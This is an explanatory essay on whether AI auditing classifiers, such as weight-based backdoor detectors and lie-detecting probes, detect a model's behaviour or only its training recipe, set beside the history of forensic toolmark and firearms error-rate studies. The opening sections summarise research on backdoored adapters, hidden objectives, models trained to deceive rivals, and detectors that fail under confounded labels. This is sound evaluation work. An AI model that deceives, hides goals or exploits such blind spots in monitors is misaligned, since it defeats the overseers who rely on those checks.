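# Do AI auditing classifiers detect what a model learned or how it was made?

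## What does an auditing classifier do, and what might it be detecting?

An auditing classifier, or detector, is a program that takes a model's weights, internal activity or answers and returns a score for whether the model has a particular behaviour. Developers and users would want to know about such behaviours before relying on the model. Examples are lying, helping with harmful requests and pursuing an undisclosed goal. Questioning the model directly is slow, and a model can answer well under questioning but badly elsewhere. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) compares a model that hides its goal to a corporate spy who does the job well while pursuing another agenda.

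To build an auditing classifier, a researcher collects models or answers whose status is known, labels each one, and trains the classifier to predict the labels. Several such classifiers have scored perfectly on their test sets. The meaning of a perfect score depends on how the researcher produced the examples, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how developers train models.

### How developers make and alter a model

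A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. The weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input, so they change with every question and every word.

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains that model, called the base model, further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that takes fewer resources: it freezes the base model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The tuned model uses W + BA in place of a frozen weight matrix W, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The product BA has the same shape as W, but storing B and A takes far fewer numbers. For GPT-3, which has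 175 billion weights, this shrank the file that a developer has to save from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. Adapters also suit auditors, because BA is exactly the change that fine-tuning made to W.

Fine-tuning methods differ in the kind of data they use. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses invented documents that describe a behaviour without demonstrating it. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of fake news stories and research abstracts about a model that flatters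 its users.

The training recipe is the particular combination of method, data format and settings. Provenance is the broader term for how a model was made, and it includes the recipe, the base model, the training data and the order of the training stages.

To test a detector, researchers build models whose hidden behaviour they already know. These are called model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Marks and colleagues built one by training a model on synthetic documents about errors in the scoring systems that developers use to train chatbots, then using SFT and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make it exploit those errors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since released 56 model organisms in *AuditBench*.

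### One score per model, or one score per answer

Some detectors use only a model's weights and give each model a single score. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built one to find adapters with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They started with 400 harmless adapters, trained on eight ordinary datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. From each adapter they took the updates to four weight matrices in one layer and computed five statistics per update, such as its overall size and how far one direction dominates it, for a total of 20 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, to give poisoned adapters high scores and harmless ones low scores. Adapters that score above a chosen threshold are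 classified as poisoned.

This detector made no mistakes on 100 new adapters, half of them poisoned. The result held for three base models, each with its own detector. The new poisoned adapters had the same two types of trigger as those in the training set.

Other detectors score each answer, usually with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to diagnostic work on what information a model's internal states contain; researchers later turned them into safety monitors. To train a probe for lying, a researcher might present the same factual statements after instructing the model to be honest and after instructing it to be dishonest, record the activations in both conditions, and fit a logistic regression to tell the conditions apart.

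A weight-based detector needs no test questions, but a probe can score only the answers a model gives. To judge the whole model with a probe, an auditor must therefore choose inputs on which the behaviour would show up.

### How to read the scores

A detector's sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that it flags. Both depend on the threshold for flagging a case, and lowering that threshold can raise them but never reduce them.

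AUC (also written AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every positive case outranks every negative one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still detect poorly in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Even at the 2% rate, an agent that took 10,000 neutral turns would still set off about 200 false alarms.

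All these measures also describe a detector's performance on only one set of cases. AUC shows how well the detector ranked the positives above the negatives in the researcher's set, but not which difference between them it used to do so.

### Behaviour, objective and recipe

When a detector gives a model a high score, the score may reflect the learned behaviour, meaning what the model now does on specified inputs, which an auditor can measure by running it. It may instead reflect the objective the developer trained the model on, whether or not the model learned it. Or it may reflect the training recipe, which a harmless model could share.

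Training on an objective does not guarantee the matching behaviour. Marks and colleagues observe that developers can train a model to show specific behaviours but lack control over the objectives it learns. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic document fine-tuning in *Believe It or Not* and found that it often, but not always, implants what they count as a genuine belief.

A weight-based detector can flag a model because of how it was trained, even when the model's harmful behavior has changed little. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained one group of adapters with DPO on reversed harmlessness preferences, so that the harmful answer counted as the better one, and a second group on reversed helpfulness preferences. The detector flagged both groups as having drifted from normal. On a benchmark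 of harmful requests, the first group complied 26.6% of the time and the second 15.3%, compared with 11.2% for the healthy adapters. The second group may have become less helpful, which the benchmark did not measure, but for an auditor looking for harmful compliance, the flags on that group were close to false alarms.

The three are easy to confuse because of their causal order. The base model, the data and the recipe together determine the weights. Given an input, the weights produce the activations, and the activations produce the answer. Paul describes the change in the weights as a static record of what training did, and activations as the result of the changed weights being applied to an input. Such a record can hold traces that have little to do with how the model behaves. In Paul's adapters, for example, the overall size of the update grew with the number of training steps, and did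 so in the same way for both kinds of reversed preference.

So a detector that reads weights has information for all three answers, and the labels have to determine which one it learns to give. They can't if every harmful example comes from one recipe and every harmless example from another. In that case, labeling the examples by whether they are harmful produces the same ones and zeros as labeling them by whether they were made with the first recipe, so training on either set of labels produces the same detector.

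*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a per-answer probe. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the task requires are therefore always the same with allies and always different with rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe only to conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. On a model that had learned through reward to deceive every rival, the probe's AUC for the truth was 0.006. It ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the required answer would. A second probe, fitted to both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations, but it also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain.

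A detector trained on aliased labels may still have picked up the right property. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, probes fitted only to ally conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Only cases where the labels disagree can show which property a detector picked up, because the training data are consistent with either.

Existing lie detectors perform just as unevenly in tests of this sort. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, the opening instruction alone predicted which answers were false. The researchers then put true and false answers under the same role-play instruction. One probe's AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while another's barely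 changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. An auditor could not have known from the first scores which probe to trust. The change also made the true answers less likely and less consistent with the instruction, so the first probe may have been responding to any of several cues.

### A detector that reads only the method

The same problem can occur when classifying whole models. Suppose 50 harmful models were all made with DPO, 50 harmless ones were all made with SFT, and a detector picks up only some trace of the training method in the weights. It gives every DPO model a score of 1 and every SFT model a score of 0. The harmful model then scores higher in all 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairings of a harmful model with a harmless one, so the AUC is 1, with full sensitivity and no false positives. Holding back 30 of the models for a final test would not reveal the problem, because method and harm coincide among those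 30 too.

The results change when the mix of methods in the test set changes. The table gives the same detector's scores. Every row uses 50 harmful and 50 harmless models and a threshold of 0.5.

| How the test models were made | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful by DPO, all harmless by SFT | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 45 harmful and 5 harmless by DPO, the rest by SFT | 0.90 | 90% | 10% |
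| 25 harmful and 25 harmless by DPO, the rest by SFT | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| All harmful by SFT, all harmless by DPO | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The second row is perhaps the most worrying. The detector has no information about harm, but its AUC of 0.90 is what we might expect from an imperfect but useful detector, and the few exceptions in each group make the test set look varied.

Paul's experiment has much the same design. All ten healthy adapters came from SFT and the fourteen with reversed preferences came from DPO, and the classifier separated the healthy adapters from each DPO group with an AUC of 1.00. A classifier of the same kind also told the two DPO groups apart perfectly, on a test set of five. Those groups differed only in their data, so the weights held information about more than the training method. But the healthy-versus-DPO comparison cannot show whether its classifier relied on the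 data, the method or both.

A detector that recognises a recipe will still catch attackers if they all poison adapters in the same way and nobody else trains adapters like that. An auditor seldom knows that either condition holds. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that the public repository Hugging Face held more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, in July 2025, and that developers often release weights without the training data. The detector in the table would pass a harmful model made with SFT and flag a harmless one made with DPO, a method that developers use to make assistants better behaved. Its score would be confident in both cases, and the auditor would have no sign that anything was wrong.

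Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they compare toolmarks, the scratches and dents that a tool or a gun leaves on a softer surface. Some of these marks come from how a factory made a whole batch of tools, and an examiner can mistake them for marks that only one tool could have left.

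## Why did toolmark comparison come under scientific criticism?

Examiners have compared toolmarks for over a century to help police trace a mark to the tool that left it. Outside criticism grew after the 1990s, when DNA tests began to clear people whom forensic testimony had helped to convict. Critics mainly doubted that examiners were justified in concluding from a close resemblance between two marks that the same tool made both.

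### How examiners compare marks

*Striated toolmarks comparison and reporting methods* (Patteet and Champod, 2024) describes two ways a hard tool marks a softer surface. Pressing leaves an impression of the tool, as when a firing pin strikes the base of a cartridge. Sliding leaves fine parallel ridges and grooves called striations, as when a bullet scrapes along the inside of a gun barrel. A screwdriver that forces open a metal box often leaves both.

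To compare a tool with a mark from a crime scene, the examiner makes fresh marks with the suspect's tool on a similar material and views both sets of marks side by side under a comparison microscope. With a gun, the examiner fires test shots and compares the bullets and cartridge cases. The examiner has to imitate the way the culprit used the tool, because one tool can leave very different marks. In computer comparisons that Patteet and Champod review, changing the angle of a screwdriver by 10 degrees made its marks distinguishable from one another. With a change of about 25 degrees, they looked like marks from different screwdrivers.

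Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Is a Match Really a Match?*, a primer on the procedure, divides the comparison into two levels. The examiner first compares class characteristics, features fixed by the tool's design, such as the width of a screwdriver blade or the number and direction of the spiral grooves in a barrel. If these differ, the examiner eliminates the tool. If they agree, any tool of the same model could still have made the mark, so the examiner then compares the microscopic detail.

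The rule for that second level comes from the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the examiners' professional body. Under AFTE's *Theory of Identification as it Relates to Toolmarks* (2011), an examiner may conclude that the same tool made two marks when their surface contours are in "sufficient agreement". The agreement must exceed the best known between marks from different tools and be consistent with that known between marks from the same tool. The examiner may then treat the likelihood that another tool made the mark as so remote that it is "a practical impossibility". AFTE says this interpretation is subjective and based on the examiner's training and experience.

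Examiners call the benchmark in this rule the best known nonmatch. It has no fixed value, and FIU's *Firearm Examiner Training* teaches trainees to determine it from their own experience. Two examiners can therefore judge the same pair of marks by different standards. An examiner who has compared only unrelated tools may also have a benchmark that is too low for tools made on the same machine.

Some examiners instead count consecutive matching striations, meaning lines that agree in an unbroken run. Patteet and Champod trace the accepted method to Alfred Biasotti, who proposed this kind of counting. An examiner who finds a run of six or more may report an identification, because no comparison of marks made by different tools had shown that many. The count is less objective than it looks, because the examiner still has to judge what qualifies as a line and whether two lines agree. An examiner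 who has found five matching lines may also be tempted to look harder for a sixth.

### Marks that a whole batch shares

Examiners distinguish class characteristics from individual characteristics, which they believe are unique to one tool and come from random irregularities in manufacture and later wear and damage. Subclass characteristics are harder to deal with. They are unintended features that a batch of tools shares from its manufacture.

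Suppose a machine shapes the tips of screwdriver blades with a steel cutter, and a chip breaks off the cutter's edge, leaving a small notch. The cutter removes no metal at the notch, so it leaves a thin ridge running up to the tip of the next blade. Every later blade gets the same ridge in the same place until the edge wears further or someone replaces the cutter. Each of these screwdrivers will scrape a groove at the same position in any soft surface. A worn cutter has many such flaws, so the blades can share a pattern of lines.

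Suppose a burglar forces a door with one screwdriver from the batch, and the police find another in a suspect's garage. The class characteristics agree because the two are the same model. Under the microscope the fine lines also agree, much better than the examiner has ever seen between unrelated screwdrivers, so this looks like sufficient agreement. But if the cutter shaped 500 blades in that condition, any of those 500 screwdrivers could have left the mark.

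AFTE has recognised the problem. Its earlier wording, which still appears in training material from NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, referred to agreement in general. In 2011 an AFTE committee changed this to agreement in "individual characteristics", to account for the possible influence of subclass marks. The committee credited an examiner, Gene Rivera, who had pointed out the need for this in a 2007 article on subclass marks in a Smith & Wesson pistol. The new wording is more accurate, but examiners now have the difficult task of deciding which marks are individual before judging whether they agree well enough.

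Examiners have ways of deciding whether a mark is particular to one tool or shared by others made the same way. They learn how factories make each kind of tool and which processes tend to repeat marks. They can inspect the working surface of the suspect's tool, or a cast of it, and discount lines that run evenly in the direction a cutter would have moved. Short, irregular features and signs of damage are better evidence because they probably arose after the tool was cut. Where possible, examiners can also obtain other tools from the same batch and check whether those leave the same marks.

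Researchers test the general claim by giving examiners marks from tools that a factory made one after another. According to NIST's *Foundational Overview of Firearm and Toolmark Identification as a Science*, the field has tested it this way for over 50 years because consecutive tools are the most likely to carry over marks. AFTE's *Testability of the Scientific Principle* lists many such studies. In one, which AFTE counts as validating the theory, 507 examiners from 20 countries correctly matched bullets to ten consecutively rifled Ruger barrels. This is evidence about those barrels, because the examiners should have confused one with the next if shared marks had dominated. However, the true barrel was always among the ten, so an examiner could succeed by choosing the closest match.

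Success on tools made by one process is also weak evidence of success on tools made by another. Patteet and Champod describe a study in which Baldwin and colleagues wrote a program to compare marks from several types of tool. Its error rate ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the type. Moulding tends to repeat the same features on every tool of the same model, while milling produces more variation. The program was also worse at telling tools apart when they were of a type its developers had not used in building it.

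Training recipes raise a similar problem for auditors of AI models. When tools share a manufacturing process, a toolmark examiner may attribute a mark to one tool even though others from the same process could have made it. The examiner is at least trying to learn where the mark came from. An auditor wants to know how a model behaves, but a classifier that detects a shared training recipe may only show how the model was made.

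### Bullet lead

Bullet-lead analysis shows that precise measurement does not prevent this kind of mistake. From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI measured the amounts of elements in the lead of crime-scene bullets and compared them with the amounts in unused cartridges in a suspect's possession. If the compositions were indistinguishable, examiners inferred that the bullets came from the same box of ammunition.

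*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), lists three assumptions behind this inference: each batch of molten lead had a uniform composition, no two batches had the same composition, and bullets from different batches were not mixed during manufacture or shipping.

The FBI asked the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academies, to review the method. In its 2004 report, the council accepted that the laboratory could measure the elements reliably but found that the assumptions did not hold. A volume of lead with one indistinguishable composition could yield as few as 12,000 bullets, enough to fill 240 boxes of 50, or more than 35 million. The council also could not rule out the same composition turning up again at another time and place. An examiner could say, at most, that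 two matching bullets could have come from the same source.

The FBI gave up the method in September 2005. It said that it still supported the science of the measurement, but that the manufacture and distribution of bullets varied too much for the matching to be reliable. A better instrument could not have fixed this, because nobody knew how many other bullets shared the composition or where they had gone. A detector that analyzes a model's weights can have the same problem. It may measure the size of an update precisely while nobody knows how many harmless models have updates of that size.

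### What the National Academies found in 2009

By 2016, DNA tests had exonerated 342 people in the United States, many of whom had been convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony. PCAST describes how FBI scientists used DNA to re-examine 170 hair comparisons from criminal cases. Of the hairs that examiners had matched under the microscope, 11% came from different people. The examiners may have applied the method correctly, since two people's hair can share the features they compared.

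The arrest of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, after the 2004 Madrid train bombings also prompted criticism. An FBI examiner had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the scene to Mayfield with "100 percent certainty". Reviewers blamed the error mainly on confirmation bias, because the examiners had found some real similarities and then thought they saw more when they went back to the blurred print.

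In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Research Council concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to consistently connect evidence to one specific source with a high degree of certainty. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for federal judges, summarises the gaps that the council identified. Few studies had measured how often examiners were right. Hardly anyone had surveyed how common particular features were in the relevant population, and without that information it is unclear how much a match proves. Examiners also had little protection from biasing information about a case and no regular way of learning of their mistakes.

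The council said that too little was known about how individual tools and guns vary to specify how many points of similarity an examiner needs. It accepted that class characteristics help narrow the pool of possible tools. A working group of firearms examiners answered that it had known of the problems "for some time" and was working on them. But a prosecutor told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the report was an "agenda-driven attack" on well-founded techniques.

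### What PCAST required in 2016

Seven years later, PCAST tried to specify what would count as proof for methods that compare features of two samples to decide whether they share a source, including fingerprint, bitemark and firearms analysis. The table pairs PCAST's main terms with counterparts for AI detectors, which PCAST did not discuss.

| Term | PCAST's meaning | Counterpart for an AI detector |
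|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | With known probability, an examiner gets the same result on samples from the same sources | The detector gives the same score when an auditor runs it again |
| Reproducible | With known probability, different examiners get the same result on the same samples | Other auditors get the same score for the same model |
| Accurate | With known probabilities, examiners are right both when the source is the same and when it differs | Sensitivity and false positive rate are known |
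| Foundational validity | Empirical studies have shown all of the above, at levels that suit the intended use | Studies have tested the detector on models like those it will meet |
| Validity as applied | A capable examiner reliably used the method in the case at hand | The auditor used the detector properly, on a model of a kind the studies covered |

Computer programs do well on the first two rows. A detector that computes fixed statistics from a file of weights will return the same score every time, in any laboratory. This is true even if it recognises only the training method, so its consistency is no evidence that it detects the behaviour.

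PCAST separated objective methods, which are defined precisely enough for a machine to carry out, from subjective ones, which depend on human judgement. Scientists can check each step of an objective method, but they cannot inspect the steps of a subjective one, so PCAST held that they must treat the examiner as a black box, by giving many examiners many independent comparisons with known answers and counting the errors. The samples have to resemble real casework and be numerous enough to yield a useful estimate. Nobody in contact with the examiners should know the answers, and the researchers should fix their analysis in advance. PCAST also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee the studies, the data to be open to other scientists, and more than one group to reach similar results.

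The requirement for realistic samples also applies to class characteristics. The Justice Department asked PCAST to consider a 2016 study of bullets and cartridge cases from eight pistols by four manufacturers. PCAST objected, among other things, that most of the comparisons were between guns of different makes. Such guns leave visibly different marks because their designs differ, so they are much easier to tell apart than two guns of the same make. Testing a detector on harmful DPO models and harmless SFT ones similarly makes its task easier.

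PCAST also criticized the theory behind toolmark comparison. It called AFTE's definition circular: an examiner may declare a common origin when there is sufficient agreement, and agreement is sufficient when the examiner is convinced that a different origin is extremely unlikely. The objection holds in practice as long as the rule's outside standard, the best known nonmatch, exists only in each examiner's memory, where nobody else can check it. But calling the rule itself circular is a little harsh, because it does include that standard.

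Much of the field's research had tried to show that every tool is unique. One example PCAST cited was a study that found small differences between the soles of 39 pairs of running shoes of the same model, all worn by the same runner. PCAST objected that any two objects differ if one looks closely enough, and that the important question is how reliably an examiner can detect the relevant differences in practice. PCAST and AFTE may disagree less about uniqueness than they seem to, since AFTE later called it "an impossible thing to prove" in a reply to a Maryland court.

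PCAST also did not accept long experience as a substitute for testing. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications. That figure assumes that every mistake had been discovered. Casework cannot provide an error rate because the true answer is rarely known. For the same reason, a developer could not establish a detector's error rate by pointing to years of use without a known failure.

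PCAST concluded that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity because only one study had an appropriate design, and the standard called for at least two. It did not conclude that examiners cannot do the job, and it left it to the courts to decide whether to admit their testimony. If courts admitted it, PCAST wanted examiners to report the measured error rates and claim no more accuracy than those rates support.

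### How examiners and the government replied

During its review, PCAST had asked AFTE for recent studies that supported the foundations of the field. AFTE (2015) first pointed to a 2005 resource kit, which a working group had compiled to help examiners prepare for admissibility hearings. When the report came out, the FBI complained that PCAST had disregarded studies that met its own criteria. A day later, the American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories objected in its *Response to Forensic Science in Federal Criminal Courts* (2016) that the report cast an unfavourable light on widely used disciplines.

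The National District Attorneys Association went further, arguing that some of these methods rest on experience rather than science and so do not need validation studies. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that none of its critics had named another way to establish that a subjective method works. The association's argument is weak on this point, because methods based on experience can still give wrong answers. Since those answers can send people to prison, someone has to measure how often they are wrong.

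The Justice Department raised a more careful objection. In a 2018 article setting out its position, Ted Hunt agreed that methods need empirical testing but thought PCAST's idea of a proper test was too narrow. The department repeated this objection in a formal statement in January 2021, arguing that black-box studies are not always necessary. It also rejected PCAST's claim that feature comparison belongs to metrology, the science of measurement. By then, HSToday reported, several courts had cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners could say about the source of a bullet. The Innocence Project and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked the department to retract the statement.

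The department's complaint has some merit, because a list of conditions can turn into a checklist, and a study that fails one condition may still be informative. Whether feature comparison counts as metrology matters less, because an examiner can name the wrong source either way.

The department also now bars its experts from claiming a zero error rate or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", and from citing the number of examinations they have done as a sign of accuracy. They still use the term "source identification", which critics regard as a claim to have singled out one tool. The rules apply only to the department's own witnesses, so an examiner from a state or local laboratory might not follow them, even in a federal case.

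### Four guidelines instead of a threshold

*Scientific Guidelines for Evaluating the Validity of Forensic Feature-Comparison Methods* (Faigman, Scurich and Albright, 2023) later proposed a broader approach than PCAST's. Its model was the Bradford Hill guidelines, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. It offers four considerations and states explicitly that they are not a checklist with a pass mark.

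- **Plausibility.** There should be a sound theory of why the method works and when it would fail. Bullet-lead analysis was weak here, since its theory of how factories make bullets was wrong.
- **Sound research design and methods.** This includes construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it claims to measure, and external validity, meaning that the results carry over to real cases.
- **Intersubjective testability.** Other researchers should be able to repeat the work and get the same result.
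- **A valid way to reason from groups to individuals.** Studies describe how a method performs over many cases, while a court wants to know about one.

Construct validity is the most pressing of these for AI detectors, because researchers who repeated an experiment with the same training recipes would reproduce a misleading score without discovering the mistake.

Toolmark examiners and their critics still disagree most about the last guideline. An examiner who calls another source a practical impossibility is making a claim about one case that no group error rate can support. In its reply to the Maryland court, AFTE suggested that readers had misunderstood "likelihood" in its theory, and that the word should mean "opportunity" rather than a statistical quantity. That reading may remove the conflict with measured error rates, but it leaves jurors with no way to tell how much weight the examiner's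 words deserve.

The National Academies' 2025 guide for judges still lists the difference between class and individual characteristics among the terms that people often confuse. It also responds to the suggestion that a second examiner's blind check could replace a validation study, saying that such a check would mostly test repeatability. Two examiners with the same training can both mistake subclass marks, which are shared by a batch of tools, for the marks of one tool. In a document on the field's research needs approved in January 2016, a committee of forensic specialists reported that it knew of no study that assessed the field's overall ability to identify subclass marks.

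According to Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, PCAST's report prompted black-box studies in a variety of fields, and courts began using the results immediately, sometimes before peer review.

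## What do black-box error-rate studies show, and what do they leave out?

A black-box study of firearms examiners measures how often they reach the right answer, regardless of their reasoning. Researchers fire a group of guns, record which gun produced each bullet or cartridge case, and send the items to examiners without that record. Each examiner compares a questioned item with items test-fired from a known gun. The pair is same-source if one gun fired both and different-source if two guns did. Calling a different-source pair a match is a false positive, and ruling out a match for a same-source pair is a false negative.

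Examiners can also answer "inconclusive", which AFTE's scale divides into three grades. A means there is some agreement but not enough for an identification, B means the marks support neither conclusion, and C means there is disagreement but not enough for an elimination.

In the main studies, examiners wrongly attributed about 1% or fewer of different-source pairs to the same source. They called between a third and two-thirds of those pairs inconclusive, so the error rate depends heavily on how one scores inconclusive answers.

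### Closed and open tests

Many of the earlier studies used closed sets, in which every questioned item came from one of the guns whose test shots the examiner also received. One is the ten-barrel Ruger test described earlier, which Brundage started in the 1990s. In *A Worldwide Study of Bullets Fired From 10 Consecutively Rifled 9MM RUGER*, Hamby, Brundage and colleagues (2018) counted 697 participants so far. Of the 6,600 answers that PCAST counted from 440 examiners in an earlier round, 6,593 were right, seven were inconclusive and none were wrong.

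A closed test makes the task easier than casework, because the examiner only has to pick the closest match. In a real case the police may have seized a gun that had nothing to do with the crime, and then even the closest match is wrong. The answers in a closed test also constrain one another. Once an examiner decides that bullets A and B came from one barrel, a third bullet must match both or neither. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, compared such tests to Sudoku.

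In an open test, some questioned items have no match among the known guns. The Miami-Dade police ran a partly open test with 165 examiners, in which two of the 15 questioned samples came from a gun with no test shots. On those two samples, the examiners made 188 eliminations and four false identifications, and answered "inconclusive" 138 times. Leaving out the inconclusives, the false positive rate was 4 in 192, or 2.1%, compared with 0.02% in four closed tests that PCAST combined. Inconclusive answers made up 42% of the answers on those two samples, compared with 0.2% in the closed tests.

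PCAST took the hundredfold gap as evidence that closed tests understate false positives. That is hard to dispute, but the size of the effect is less certain because the tests also used different guns. Open tests also do not always give rates near 2%. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a false positive rate of 0.08% in one open test with bullets from 30 consecutively machined Beretta barrels.

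### One table, three error rates

In 2016, PCAST judged only one study of firearms examiners to be properly designed: *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014). Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues ran it at the Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory with no ties to the police, using cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger SR9 pistols.

Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets, each with three cartridge cases from one pistol and one questioned case. The questioned case came from the same pistol in five sets and from a different pistol in the other ten. No pistol appeared in more than one of an examiner's sets, so solving one set didn't help with another. The researchers wanted to measure individuals rather than laboratories, so they asked examiners not to have colleagues check their answers.

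| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source sets | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different-source sets | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The false positive rate comes from the bottom row, and there are three ways to calculate it:

- If inconclusives count as correct, the rate is 22 in 2,178, which is 1.0% or 1 in 99.
- If one leaves them out, it is 22 in 1,443, which is 1.5% or 1 in 66.
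- If they count as errors, it is 757 in 2,178, which is 34.8% or about 1 in 3.

Baldwin and colleagues reported the 1.0% false positive rate. PCAST preferred the 1.5%, arguing that evidence used against a defendant will usually come from a conclusive examination. Neither endorsed the 34.8%. The false negative rate varies much less with the scoring, from 0.4% if inconclusives count as correct to 1.4% if they count as errors.

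The average of 1% also describes few of the examiners, because five of the 218 made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Baldwin and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each examiner has a personal error rate, and estimated the average at 0.94%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36% to 2.26%. PCAST wanted courts to hear an upper limit of 1 in 46 alongside its estimate of 1 in 66. Assuming that every examiner has the same error rate gives about the same upper limit, so PCAST's limit is probably too low.

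The design had other weaknesses. Every examiner got the same split of five and ten, so examiners who compared notes could have discovered it. All the pistols were new and of one model. One forensic scientist complained to PCAST that they had not been made consecutively, since consecutively made pistols would have been a harder test of marks shared by a batch. However, their serial numbers all fall within a range of about 350, so some may have been made with the same tooling. The report had also not been peer reviewed when PCAST relied on it. A later version appeared as *A study of examiner accuracy in cartridge case comparisons. Part 1*.

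### Harder guns and used guns

The FBI then sponsored a larger study with the Ames Laboratory, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. Monson and colleagues, who work at the FBI, describe how the team tried to make the comparisons difficult. Most of the barrels and slides were new and were made consecutively or in sequence, so batch marks were likely. The Jimenez pistols had a reputation for leaving such marks. The ammunition was steel, which takes marks less well than brass. Every comparison involved guns of the same make and model.

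In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues instead used 14 Beretta and 14 HiPoint pistols that had circulated among the public. Their 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons, and the number of same-source sets varied randomly from three to five out of eight.

The table applies the same three calculations to the different-source pairs in each study.

| Study | False identifications | Eliminations | Inconclusives | Rate if inconclusives are correct | Rate if left out | Rate if errors |
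|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 22 | 1,421 | 735 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,375 | 1,434 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 20 | 961 | 1,861 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 5 | 572 | 323 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36.4% |

These studies are good evidence that the examiners who took part seldom declared a match between two different guns, even when the guns were chosen to be confusing. They also partly meet PCAST's demand for more than one sound study. As before, a few examiners made most of the errors. In the FBI study, about 80% of examiners made no errors on bullets, while one declared matches for 4 of 18 different-source bullet sets.

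It is less clear whether examiners can recognise batch marks. The FBI study's false positive rate for cartridge cases was almost the same as the earlier Ames rate, even though the FBI study used consecutively made parts. But examiners called 51% of different-source pairs inconclusive, against 34% in the Ames study, so some of the added difficulty may have led to inconclusive answers instead of false positives. A black-box study does not record why an examiner made a mistake, so the 46 false identifications in the FBI study could have come from batch marks, poor marks or carelessness. The study left the effects of manufacture to another paper.

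### Are inconclusive answers errors?

Khan and Carriquiry cite trial testimony that Collaborative Testing Services, which sells proficiency tests to laboratories, counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. It seems to have stopped partly because error rates on firearms tests were high.

Examiners have a reasonable case for allowing "inconclusive" as an answer. A bullet can hit a wall, corrode or slide through a dirty barrel, and the surviving marks may be too poor to support a conclusion. Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source and so cannot be wrong about it. They add that the option prevents mistaken identifications by examiners who would otherwise have to guess.

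Poor-quality marks cannot explain most of the inconclusive results in these studies, though. In the first Ames study, examiners judged only 2.3% of the known cartridge cases unsuitable for comparison, and they called 1% of the same-source sets inconclusive, compared with 34% of the different-source sets. The same pistols produced both kinds of set, so the marks should have been about equally clear.

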